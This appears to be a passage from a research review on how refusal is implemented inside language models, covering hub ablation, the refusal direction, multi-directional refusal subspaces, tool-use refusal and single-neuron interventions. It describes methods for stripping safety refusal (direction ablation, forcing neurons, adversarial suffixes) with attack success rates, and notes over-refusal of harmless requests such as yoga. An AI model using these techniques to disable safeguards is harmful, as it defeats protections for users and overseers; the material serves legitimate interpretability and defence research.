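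The other models' scores probably also fell to the level of random guessing. If all five ended at 25%, their starting scores would have been about 46%, 59%, 65%, 75% and 83%, which is plausible for models of these sizes. In that case, the larger models' scores dropped more because they started higher, and the larger drops do not mean that larger models rely more on their hubs.

It is also hard to tell what went wrong from a score at the level of guessing. A model that has lost its knowledge of law and one that can no longer understand a sentence would both score 25%. The result is consistent with an integrator, but also with a general breakdown.

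The comparison with random coordinates is only partly informative, because setting a coordinate to zero is a bigger change when its value is normally large. The most active coordinates are a fairer comparison, and silencing hubs still did more harm than silencing those. Silencing the coordinates with the lowest degree did much less harm. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost only 2.86% of its accuracy when the researchers silenced the lowest-degree tenth.

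He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, found the same ordering in two models that answer questions about images. Silencing the 1% of coordinates with the highest degree lowered accuracy more than silencing the most active 1% or a random 1%. Two of the researchers also worked on the earlier study, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The team also turned a few hubs up or down without silencing them. Even small changes hurt performance, and turning a hub up did about as much harm as turning it down.

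Other researchers have caused a collapse by removing even fewer units, not chosen by degree. According to *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-parameter model destroyed every ability tested. Performance collapsed past a certain point instead of worsening steadily. But models differ greatly in how fragile they are. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), removing five neurons was enough to make the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B produce only the end-of-text marker. InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, collapsed only after losing at least 1,200.

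### Correlation is not wiring

An edge in Zheng's graph shows that two coordinates correlate, not that one affects the other. Both are in the same layer and are recorded at the same moment, so neither can have acted on the other there. They may correlate because one earlier component writes to both, or because both respond to the same words. He et al. built their graphs in the same way and say that they are not literal wiring diagrams. The tables behind lesion network mapping have the same weakness.

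A high degree in this graph therefore means that a coordinate varies with many others. The coordinate could be a hub that many signals pass through, or it could closely follow the most common pattern of activity in the layer.

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measure the two kinds of connection between attention heads separately. For each pair of heads in different layers, they calculate from the weights alone how closely the directions the earlier head writes to align with those the later head reads from. This alignment is the counterpart of nerve fibres between brain regions. They also measure how strongly the heads' activity correlates while the model reads a large body of text.

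Li and colleagues warn that the second measure is easily distorted. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so their activity can rise and fall together even if they are otherwise unrelated. They say this shared input can inflate the correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude, so they subtract the effect of the stream's overall size before building their graph. Zheng's graph uses the raw correlations, all within a single layer.

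The ablation results still hold despite this objection, since silencing the high-degree coordinates did ruin the models' scores. But it is doubtful that these coordinates matter *because* they have many connections. Silencing a coordinate of the stream also resembles cutting white matter more than destroying a brain region, because it erases what all the earlier components wrote there, before any later component can read it. As with Reber's patients, much of the harm may therefore come from cutting shared connections.

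### Are the hubs just extreme activations?

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of values in the stream can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these values occurred in just two coordinates, and only at the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depended on the text's content. Sun and colleagues concluded that the values act as fixed offsets that the model needs to function, and that they cause many heads to attend to the tokens where they occur.

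*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the extreme activations to unusually large weights. These activations attract attention from other positions in the text, so they also affect tokens whose own values are normal. Damage to one or two coordinates could therefore disturb the processing of a whole passage.

Zheng's hubs might be, or include, these same coordinates. Both stay the same whatever the text, and *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found massive activations in Qwen models, the family that Zheng's team ablated. These activations first appear in the feed-forward half of the first layer, and the residual stream carries them forward, so they would still be present in a middle layer.

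Extreme values could also create hubs simply because of how correlation is calculated. Suppose two coordinates vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1, over a passage of 500 tokens, except that both jump to 100 at the first token. That one token raises their correlation from about 0 to about 0.95. All coordinates that jump at the first token would then correlate strongly with one another and have a high degree, even if they had nothing else in common.

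Turning hubs either up or down does harm, according to He. That also fits this explanation, since a model that relies on a fixed offset would perform worse after any change to it.

But extreme activations probably don't explain all the hubs. The top 1% of coordinates by degree contains 9 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 51 in the largest, while massive activations usually occupy only a few. If the hubs were just the most active coordinates, silencing either group would have done the same damage, but silencing the hubs did more. Nobody seems to have checked which hubs have massive activations. That would be easy to do, and another test would be to recalculate every coordinate's degree without the first token and see which hubs remain.

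*Outlier dimensions* are a separate group that take extreme values for most inputs, not just at special tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied those in the last layer and found that they push a model towards predicting common words. These last-layer dimensions are less likely to explain Zheng's result, which came from a middle layer.

If the hubs turn out to be massive activations, they would still be useful. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether such extreme values arise only because the residual stream serves too many functions. Small models trained with a separate, protected channel for the answer developed the same extreme values inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the values larger. But an offset that keeps attention stable differs from an integrator that combines information from many sources. Losing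 the offset would harm many abilities because they all depend on stable attention.

### Evidence for specialised parts

Experiments on MLP neurons suggest that language models are more modular. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, four abilities that rely on different networks in the human brain.

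Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers gave every MLP neuron a score:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's activity would shift the model towards the right answer. A neuron scores high only if it responds differently to the two problems and the answer depends on that response. For each task, Han and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons. They then gave the model a *different* task and replaced those neurons' activity with its values on the alternative version of the problem.

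Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

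This is good evidence of specialisation, though the size of the effect depends on the method. Replacing a neuron's activity with its value for a different problem gives the model misleading information. When the researchers instead set the neurons to zero in one of the models, the drop shrank from 32.9 points to 6.2 within formal reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.5 within social reasoning, but it was still larger within a domain than across domains. The separation between domains also weakened as they included more neurons. With the top 5% in the same model, tasks in the same domain lost 43 points and tasks in other domains lost almost 17. So the highest-ranked neurons are the most specialised, and many of those below them serve several domains.

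Social reasoning is the domain closest to refusal, because it includes judging whether an action is moral or appropriate. It also has the weakest evidence, since the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant. Judging an action and declining to help with it may also depend on different parts of a model, as judgement and behaviour seem to have depended on different parts of EVR's brain.

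The method could also miss hubs. A neuron that is equally active on both versions of a problem scores zero, however much the model depends on it, so a hub that is always active would score zero too. Han's specialised neurons and Zheng's hubs can therefore exist in the same model. The specialised neurons would do separate computations and pass their results through a shared stream, which would fail as a whole if a few of its coordinates were removed.

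In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for specialised groups of neurons without choosing tasks in advance. They ran ten million pieces of text through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded which MLP neurons mattered most for each prediction. They then linked neurons that mattered together more often than chance would predict, given how often each one mattered. This correction stops a neuron from gaining links just by being important everywhere. Finally, they looked for tightly linked groups and tested them by ablation.

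One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". The model's predictions changed greatly when the researchers removed these six neurons, but hardly changed when they kept the six and removed almost all of the other 86,000 or so MLP neurons in the same layers. However, groups of up to 128 neurons could account for at least one layer's contribution in only 10.3% of new texts, against 3% for random groups.

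These groups differ in how much redundancy they have. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons made almost no difference, even though one of them could produce most of the effect alone, but removing three could badly disrupt the prediction. In a group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron was enough to do this. The same model therefore contains both redundant parts and parts with no backup, so results for one behaviour may not hold for another.

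Shilov and colleagues also found 17 neurons that ranked among the most important in their layers for more than a fifth of all texts. These neurons are the closest thing to hubs in the study. The researchers left them out of the specialised groups and kept them active when testing whether a group was sufficient. The groups may therefore work only when these 17 neurons are active, and the study does not show what happens without them.

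### Parts that matter only in combination

Counting connections does not show whether a component combines information or only passes it on. *Synergy* is an attempt to measure this. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that the information two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y splits into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

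Information from two sources is redundant if either source alone provides it, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. If two people each toss a coin, you need both results to know whether the coins match. That information is entirely synergistic, and losing either result destroys it. If two people report the same toss, their information is redundant, and one report is enough.

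Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this to four families of language models. They recorded how strongly each attention head responded at each of 100 generated tokens, and estimated how much synergistic and redundant information each pair of heads carried about its own next state. In one model they used larger units called experts instead of heads. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. This pattern was missing at the start of training and appeared gradually.

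The researchers then removed heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, which changed the models' output more than removing heads in random order. They also added random noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on mathematics problems. Noise in the most synergistic quarter harmed performance the most, and noise in the most redundant quarter harmed it the least.

This is some evidence for integrators in the middle layers. But the noise experiment tested only mathematics, so it can't show that the damage was broad. Riedl and Rosas add that the method examines heads only in pairs and would miss information that requires three or more heads. Rosas worked on both papers. The method also leaves out the MLPs, which hold a large share of a model's parameters.

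### The missing test of refusal

No published study seems to have removed a model's hubs and then measured refusal. No study seems to have calculated the degree or participation coefficient of the components that refusal depends on, either. There is therefore no direct answer yet to whether refusal depends on a hub.

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) comes closest to sorting the parts of a language model into kinds of hub. The researchers linked blocks of weights in three Llama-based models according to the skills each block supports, found groups of closely linked blocks, and calculated each block's participation coefficient. The values varied widely, and many blocks had links well beyond their own group. But a link here means that two blocks support similar skills, not that one affects the other. The groups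 also had little practical importance, since training only the blocks matched to a skill gave no clear advantage over training the same number of random blocks. The researchers did not remove the best-connected blocks to see what failed.

A better experiment than repeating Zheng's ablation with harmful requests would be to silence hubs a few at a time and measure refusal, recognition of harm and several unrelated abilities at each step. A model reduced to guessing on MMLU, as in Zheng's ablation, may be unable to write a coherent refusal or a coherent answer, so its refusal rate would be very little evidence of whether refusal depends on hubs.

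Researchers could also start with components already known to be necessary for refusal, and calculate their degree and participation coefficient in a graph whose edges are measured effects between components. They would have to compare the results with those for other components in the same layers, since a component in the middle of a model may look like a hub just because of its position.

Zheng's result implies that an intervention that ends refusal but leaves a model's MMLU score almost unchanged can't have worked by silencing the top 1% of hubs in a middle layer, because that would have made the score collapse. The intervention could still have disabled a provincial hub. It could also have removed only a small part of what the hubs carry, since removing a direction from the residual stream can change hundreds of coordinates slightly.

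## Is refusal carried by one direction in a model's activity?

The best-known way to stop a model refusing is to remove one direction from its residual stream. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Removing it greatly reduced refusal and barely affected most other abilities. Other researchers have since found further refusal directions. A direction is also a poor guide to which parts of a model produce refusal.

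### The refusal direction

The researchers recorded a model's stream while it read harmful instructions, and again while it read harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

d = (mean activity on harmful requests) − (mean activity on harmless requests)

Dividing d by its own length gives r, which points the same way and has length 1. Ablation removes the part of the stream's activity x that lies along r:

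x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r. Suppose the stream had only two coordinates, with an average of (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then d = (4, 0) and r = (1, 0). If a request produces x = (3, 4), then r·x = 3, and ablation turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). In a real stream, r can have many nonzero coordinates, but ablation still removes only one dimension.

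Arditi and colleagues measured the effect on 159 harmful requests from a standard test. The table shows the share of these requests that each model answered. A system prompt is the instructions that a model receives before the conversation.

| Model | Unmodified (%) | Direction removed, default system prompt (%) | Direction removed, no system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
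| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

With their default system prompt, the Llama-2 models still refused most requests after the researchers removed the direction, so their refusal did not depend on that direction alone. The prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but the researchers found that its wording did not fully explain the difference.

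Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. So the direction was nearly sufficient for refusal and, in most of the tests, nearly necessary.

The models' other abilities changed little. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some rose. Silencing hubs, by contrast, had probably reduced the MMLU scores of Zheng's models to chance level. Scores fell consistently only on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where they dropped by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

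The side effects are small partly because of how the researchers chose the direction. They computed many candidates for each model and kept one that controlled refusal while changing other behaviour little. But such a direction had to exist for them to choose it, and they found one in all 13 models.

### Why a direction is not a component

A direction is a pattern in the stream, and many components can write to it or read from it. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads whose output contributed most to the refusal direction. They added an *adversarial suffix*, a string of text, usually meaningless to a human reader, that makes a model answer a harmful request. The eight heads shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix, and their contribution to the direction fell sharply. Because the suffix changes only the input, this is some evidence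 that the unmodified model uses the direction, but the researchers analysed only one suffix in one model.

The ablation acts at every layer and every position in the text, which has the same effect as preventing every head and every MLP in the model from writing along r. It therefore can't show which of them normally produce the signal. Arditi and colleagues found a shared channel for refusal that can be separated from most other abilities. Such a channel could exist without refusal being located in one part of the model.

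Removing the direction at one layer at a time helps show where refusal depends on it. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, did this in five models that accept speech. They scored how strongly each model favoured opening its answer with a refusal, with positive scores favouring refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni the average score on harmful requests was 6.85. Removing the direction at one layer past the middle lowered the score by 7.10, while removing it at an early layer lowered the score by only 0.10. Refusal therefore did not depend on the direction at the early layer, even though the model's activity there already distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly.

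The effect also spanned a broad band of layers and was still about half its maximum near the end of the network. When Foo and Lee removed the direction from a run of early and middle layers together, the score fell by 6.01. One explanation is that later layers restore the signal when a single early layer loses it. They could not confirm this, because one of the layers in that run had a large effect on its own.

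The same direction seems to carry refusal for both text and speech. When researchers removed a direction computed from written requests while the model was processing spoken ones, the effect was 99% as large as when they removed a direction computed from speech. However, all the recordings were word-for-word readings of written requests, so the model may have been transcribing them internally.

The harmless requests in Foo and Lee's main test came from templates, while the harmful ones had more natural wording. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, its effect shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, so much of the original direction may have reflected wording rather than harm. A change in the score also did not always change the answer. Ablation lowered the score by similar amounts in four models, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni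 and none in DeSTA2.5. Foo and Lee therefore say that they located where refusal depends on the direction, not where the model computes refusal.

### Correcting the zero point

Ablation sets the activity along r to zero, but a harmless request doesn't normally produce zero. In the two-coordinate example, the harmless average along r was 1. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, therefore proposed moving the activity to the harmless average:

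x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

Here m is the mean activity on harmless requests. With m = (1, 2), this turns (3, 4) into (1, 4) instead of (0, 4). A function with such a constant offset is called *affine*.

Marshall and colleagues tested the idea on ten models, including one recurrent network, which carries a running memory from token to token instead of using attention. Plain ablation made this network produce meaningless characters, but with the correction it wrote coherent answers to harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, the corrected method also gave closer control than adding the direction, since one setting made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests and another made it answer both.

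This refines the first claim, but one direction still controls refusal. The recurrent network wrote nonsense after losing a direction because setting the direction's value to zero had pushed the network outside its normal range. A model that writes nonsense after a similar ablation may therefore not have lost an integrator.

### One direction or several?

The more serious challenge is that other directions also control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions to control refusal instead of computing them from averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found up to five directions at right angles to one another that control refusal, as does any mixture of them in positive amounts. These mixtures form a *cone* of up to five dimensions. The weakest mixtures became less effective as the number of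 dimensions grew, but this decline was slower in larger models.

Two directions at right angles can still belong to one mechanism. When the researchers removed one, the other often weakened in later layers, because the layers in between had mixed them. So they applied a stricter test, in which removing either direction had to leave the other's strength unchanged throughout the network. Several directions passed, and removing any one of them produced harmful answers more often than removing a random direction. Each additional direction had a weaker effect than the ones before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together gave a higher attack success rate than removing one, and with four or more the rate exceeded that of the original difference-of-means direction.

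This counts against the literal claim that a single direction carries refusal. It doesn't show that the directions are redundant copies, since a true backup would have kept refusal going when another direction was removed. The model may instead add up evidence. Suppose it refuses when the total along three directions reaches 6. A borderline request that scores 3, 2 and 2 totals 7, and removing any one direction takes it below 6. A clearly harmful request that scores 5, 4 and 4 is still refused if any one direction is removed, but not if any two are. Removing any one direction would then end some refusals, and removing more would end more, as happened in Gemma.

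The number of directions found may also depend partly on the search method. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced using the original direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the directions from being fully distinct. Their results strengthen the original finding on selectivity. Removing a single trained direction lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than removing the difference-of-means direction, so part of the earlier loss came from an imprecise choice of direction.

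*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. It compared 11 sets of requests in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some requests were harmful, and others were incomplete, impossible for the model to fulfil, or harmless but refused by mistake. The directions differed, with a cosine similarity typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles.

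Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. With each one, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92% of the requests it should decline and at least 93% of harmless ones. The style of refusal varied, with some directions leading the model to mention laws and dangers and others leading it to point out that it was not human.

The directions were much less interchangeable when removed. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions undid at most about 14% of the refusals in a mixed test, while removing a single direction computed from all 11 sets together undid 81%. Removing this pooled direction undid 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama 3.

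A small example shows how adding and removing can differ in this way. Suppose the first of three coordinates is common to all refusals, the second is specific to dangerous requests and the third is specific to impossible ones. The refusal directions for these two kinds of request are then (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either direction raises the common coordinate by the same amount. But removing the first direction from (2, 0, 2), the activity produced by an impossible request, leaves (1, −1, 2), so half of the common signal remains. Averaging over 11 kinds of request shrinks the specific parts, so the pooled direction lies almost along the common coordinate.

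Joad and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a small core of features that recurred across different kinds of refusal, and a larger set that went with particular topics or styles.

The study's ablation figures are not entirely consistent, however. Removing a direction derived from safety refusals reportedly made those refusals collapse, but removing what seems to be the same direction in the mixed test undid only 2% to 14% of refusals. The mixture also included incomplete and impossible requests, which can explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. And the intervention that worked best across all three models still removed only one direction. So this study too refines the original claim. There are several refusal directions, but they share a large common part.

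Removing several directions can weaken refusal more than removing one. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing five directions instead of one raised the attack success rate from 77% to 96% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 73% to 94% in Qwen3 1.7B. Removing three was no better than removing one in either model. In a control test, removing as many as ten random directions left refusal unchanged in Qwen3 8B and 14B but weakened it in Qwen3 1.7B. Refusals of harmless requests seem to be less concentrated in a few directions than refusals of harmful ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), capturing 80% of the variation in a model's activity took substantially more dimensions for refusals of harmless requests.

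Training may explain why refusal is so concentrated in the first place. Many of the sample refusals that a model learns from begin with the same words, so each example pushes the model's activity the same way. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, makes this precise with the *stable rank*, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of vectors spreads. For the first words that the model learns to produce, it is

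stable rank = 1 / f

where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common first token. If all of them start the same way, the stable rank is 1. If four openings are equally common, it is 4. The formula describes the training examples and not the model itself, but in experiments on a model with one billion parameters, more varied openings did spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to remove with one direction.

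Newer models also differ in how easily they lose refusal. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) removed directions from five pairs of older and newer models, then compared their refusal rates. The newer model's rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than its predecessor's, depending on the pair and method.

### Refusal when a model can use tools

Most of these experiments tested refusal in conversation, but models now also act through tools, such as programs that send email or query a database. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests in both settings. All eight refused less often when they had the relevant tools and an instruction to use them. Refusal fell by between 15.5 percentage points, in Gemma-4-12B, and 84.4 points, in Llama-3.1-8B,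 where it dropped from 94% of requests to 10%. Making the tools available lowered refusal in every model, even when the instructions still asked for an answer in prose.

The researchers then weakened a refusal direction by degrees:

x′ = x − λr(r·x)

A dose λ of 1 removes the direction completely, while a dose of 0.5 turns the earlier (3, 4) into (1.5, 4). For requests that a model had refused both in conversation and with tools, refusal with tools failed at a lower dose in every model where the researchers could measure both. They counted only doses at which the model could still carry out harmless tasks.

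Rodríguez and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because a direction may fit one setting better than the other. Adversarial suffixes, which do not depend on any choice of direction, also broke refusal in tool use more often than refusal in conversation. This held in all seven models tested, though with only 8 to 12 requests per model.

A single channel could also explain a lower breaking point. Suppose a request produces activity of 3 along r, and the model refuses in conversation if at least 1 remains but with tools only if at least 2 remains. Halving the activity leaves 1.5, which is enough for a refusal in conversation but not with tools. The measurements partly fit this explanation, since models that registered the same degree of harm were less likely to refuse when they had tools.

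But the channel seems to be only partly shared. The directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in the two settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, while two estimates from the same setting had a similarity of 0.94 or higher. Each direction could still identify harmful requests in the other setting fairly well. In seven of the eight models, silencing the neurons most specific to one setting weakened that setting's harm signal more than silencing those most specific to the other. A direction found in conversation may therefore miss part of what refusal depends on when the same model can take actions.

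### Selectivity and the four accounts

Removing the direction does little damage to a model's other abilities, which counts against the integrator account. If reasoning or factual recall also depended on this direction, scores on MMLU and mathematics should have fallen along with refusal. A narrow dependence might not show up on benchmarks, but a broad loss would have been hard to miss.

This argument applies to the direction, not to the components that write to it. Suppose a head adds (3, 4) to the residual stream, and the model uses the first coordinate for refusal and the second for arithmetic. Ablating the refusal direction r leaves (0, 4), so arithmetic survives. Removing the whole head would damage both. A connector hub could therefore supply the refusal signal, and ablating the direction would not reveal the hub's role.

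A specialist and a gate both remain possible, since these benchmarks do not test whether a model without the direction still recognizes harm.

Whether components are redundant is also an open question. If ten heads each wrote enough along r to trigger a refusal, the model would still refuse after any one of them was removed, but ablating r would remove the contribution of all ten. Strong redundancy among directions is less plausible, because removing one direction often ends most refusals. However, Llama-2 models kept refusing under their default system prompt even after the direction was ablated, which suggests that some models have a partial backup.

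## How few neurons or attention heads does refusal depend on?

Many components can write to the refusal direction, so removing the direction can't show how many of them refusal depends on. Researchers have to change the neurons and attention heads themselves to find out. Two teams did this in 2026 and got results that seem to conflict. One team stopped most refusals by changing a single MLP neuron. The other silenced 50 neurons, and the model worded its refusals differently but almost never helped with a harmful request. Both teams tested Qwen3-4B, so a difference between models can't fully explain the results.

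### One neuron against fifty

In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest has more than two million MLP neurons. In each model, they held one neuron at an unusual value while the model read and answered harmful requests. On 100 requests not used to choose the neuron, the attack success rate averaged 91.7%, ranging from 77% in the smallest model to 98% in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the refusal direction at every layer of the same models gave an only slightly higher rate of 93.1%.

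This blunt version lowered MMLU scores by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and by 18.2 in Llama-3.1-70B. A gentler version, which pushed the neuron far only when the request itself had activated it, still had an attack success rate of 90.4%. It lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 points and school mathematics scores by 0.1.

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) silenced 50 of the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B and gave the model 520 harmful requests. The form of the reply changed in 80% of cases, but only three replies complied, and all three contained disclaimers. In 57% of cases the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal and unethical, often describing the legal consequences. Another 18% of replies became hedged and hard to classify.

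Silencing Liu's 50 neurons lowered the model's preference for opening with a refusal by 64% on the requests used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Silencing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Yet in the same model, changing Kazemi's single neuron produced compliance with nearly every request. That neuron is not among Liu's 50, which all come later in the network.

### Stimulation and lesion

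The main reason both results can hold is that the two teams did different things to the neurons. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed pattern w to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity a. Its contribution along the refusal direction r is therefore

contribution = a(w·r)

Silencing the neuron sets a to 0, which removes only this contribution. Setting the neuron to another value m changes the total by (m − a)(w·r). If m is large and has the opposite sign to a, this change can be many times the neuron's normal contribution.

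Suppose three neurons each contribute 2 towards refusal on a harmful request, and the model refuses if the total is at least 3. Silencing any one neuron lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the model still refuses. Forcing one neuron to contribute −6 makes the total 2 + 2 − 6 = −2, so the model complies. An experimenter who only forced neurons could conclude that refusal depends on each of them, even though the model still refuses when any one is silenced.

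Kazemi's team did something similar. They gave each neuron's activation the opposite sign from its normal response to harmful requests and made it several times as large. They also tried setting it to zero, but that wasn't the most effective value in any of the seven models. In Qwen3-14B, they found three neurons that could each end refusal when forced, as in the example. This shows that forcing one of these neurons can switch refusal off, but testing whether refusal normally depends on it requires silencing it.

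Kazemi and colleagues describe each neuron as "causally sufficient to gate refusal behavior". That is fair if it means that changing the neuron is enough to stop the model refusing. Forcing the neuron to an extreme value can't establish the stronger claim that the model's refusals normally pass through it.

Some evidence suggests that the forced neurons work through the shared refusal direction. In two of the seven models, the chosen neuron's output was closer to that direction than the output of any other neuron in its layer. But the cosine similarity was only 0.17 to 0.19, so about 3% of the output's squared length lies along the refusal direction. A push strong enough to cancel refusal would also add a lot of unrelated activity. This may be why the blunt version did so much harm. The model with the largest loss on MMLU was also the one whose neuron Kazemi's team had pushed furthest beyond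 its normal range.

The gentler version lowers MMLU scores only slightly, partly because these neurons are nearly inactive on harmless requests and so are barely changed during the test. But that inactivity is still evidence against their being integrators, since a neuron that is nearly inactive during ordinary questions can't be contributing much to the answers. The blunt version probably lowered MMLU scores by adding disruptive activity, not by removing anything the model needed.

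Silencing a component can mislead because, as with directions, zero isn't necessarily a neutral value (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). This matters little for Kazemi's neurons, since their usual value on harmless requests is close to zero, but it could matter for others. Ablation may also activate dormant backups. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) draws on earlier work to argue that ablation can therefore understate a component's role, while copying activity from one run into another can overstate it.

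Liu's team also copied the activity of the fifty neurons from a harmful request into six harmless ones, and the model refused all six. The copied values came from the model's own activity, so the test was less artificial than forcing a neuron far outside its range. The fifty neurons can start a refusal, although the model usually still refuses without them.

The same approach can make refusal more reliable. In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) held between about 0.1% and 0.2% of the neurons in two Qwen models at the level they normally reach on harmful requests, and did the same with small sets in two Llama models. With the larger of two sets of neurons, the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell to at most 2.0%. Scores for general helpfulness fell by 0.5% to 5.3%. The defence supplies a signal of harm that the wording of a request can't suppress, so it too shows what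 the neurons can trigger, but not whether ordinary refusals need them.

### What counts as a refusal

The studies also measure refusal differently. A model that warns that a request is illegal and gives no help has still refused it. By that standard, Liu's intervention left refusal almost intact and removed only its usual wording. A test that searches replies for phrases such as "I can't" would have recorded a large loss of refusal.

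This can't explain Kazemi's result, because one of that team's two automated judges counted an attack as successful only if the answer was unsafe. Its average success rate was 91.9%, almost the same as the other judge's. But it does affect how to read the largest study that silenced neurons, *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026). Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra set 0.1% of the MLP neurons to zero in eight chat models, about seven times the share that Liu silenced and more than 2,000 neurons in the largest Llama. They gave each model 100 harmful requests and looked for phrases that signal a refusal.

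| Model | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 90 | 34 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 84 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 86 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78 | 8 |

These are real lesions, and they removed more than half of the refusals in six of the eight models. But when a language model scored how harmful and compliant the answers were, the scores rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. Many replies that no longer contained a refusal phrase must therefore have given little harmful help, like the warnings in Liu's experiment.

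The exact figures also need some caution, because the unmodified Llama-3.2 1B has a refusal rate of 43% in a second set of tests in the same study, compared with 90% in the table. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to the prompts they used to choose the neurons, but that choice shouldn't affect an unmodified model.

Liu's paper contains a similar puzzle. Silencing the same fifty neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance in a small test, but only 3 of 520 in a large one. The small test used the requests that had helped to identify the neurons, and it covered only the first 60 tokens of each reply. A reply that opens without a refusal and then turns into a warning could count as compliance in the small test but not in the large one. This would explain much of the gap, though Liu and colleagues don't test it.

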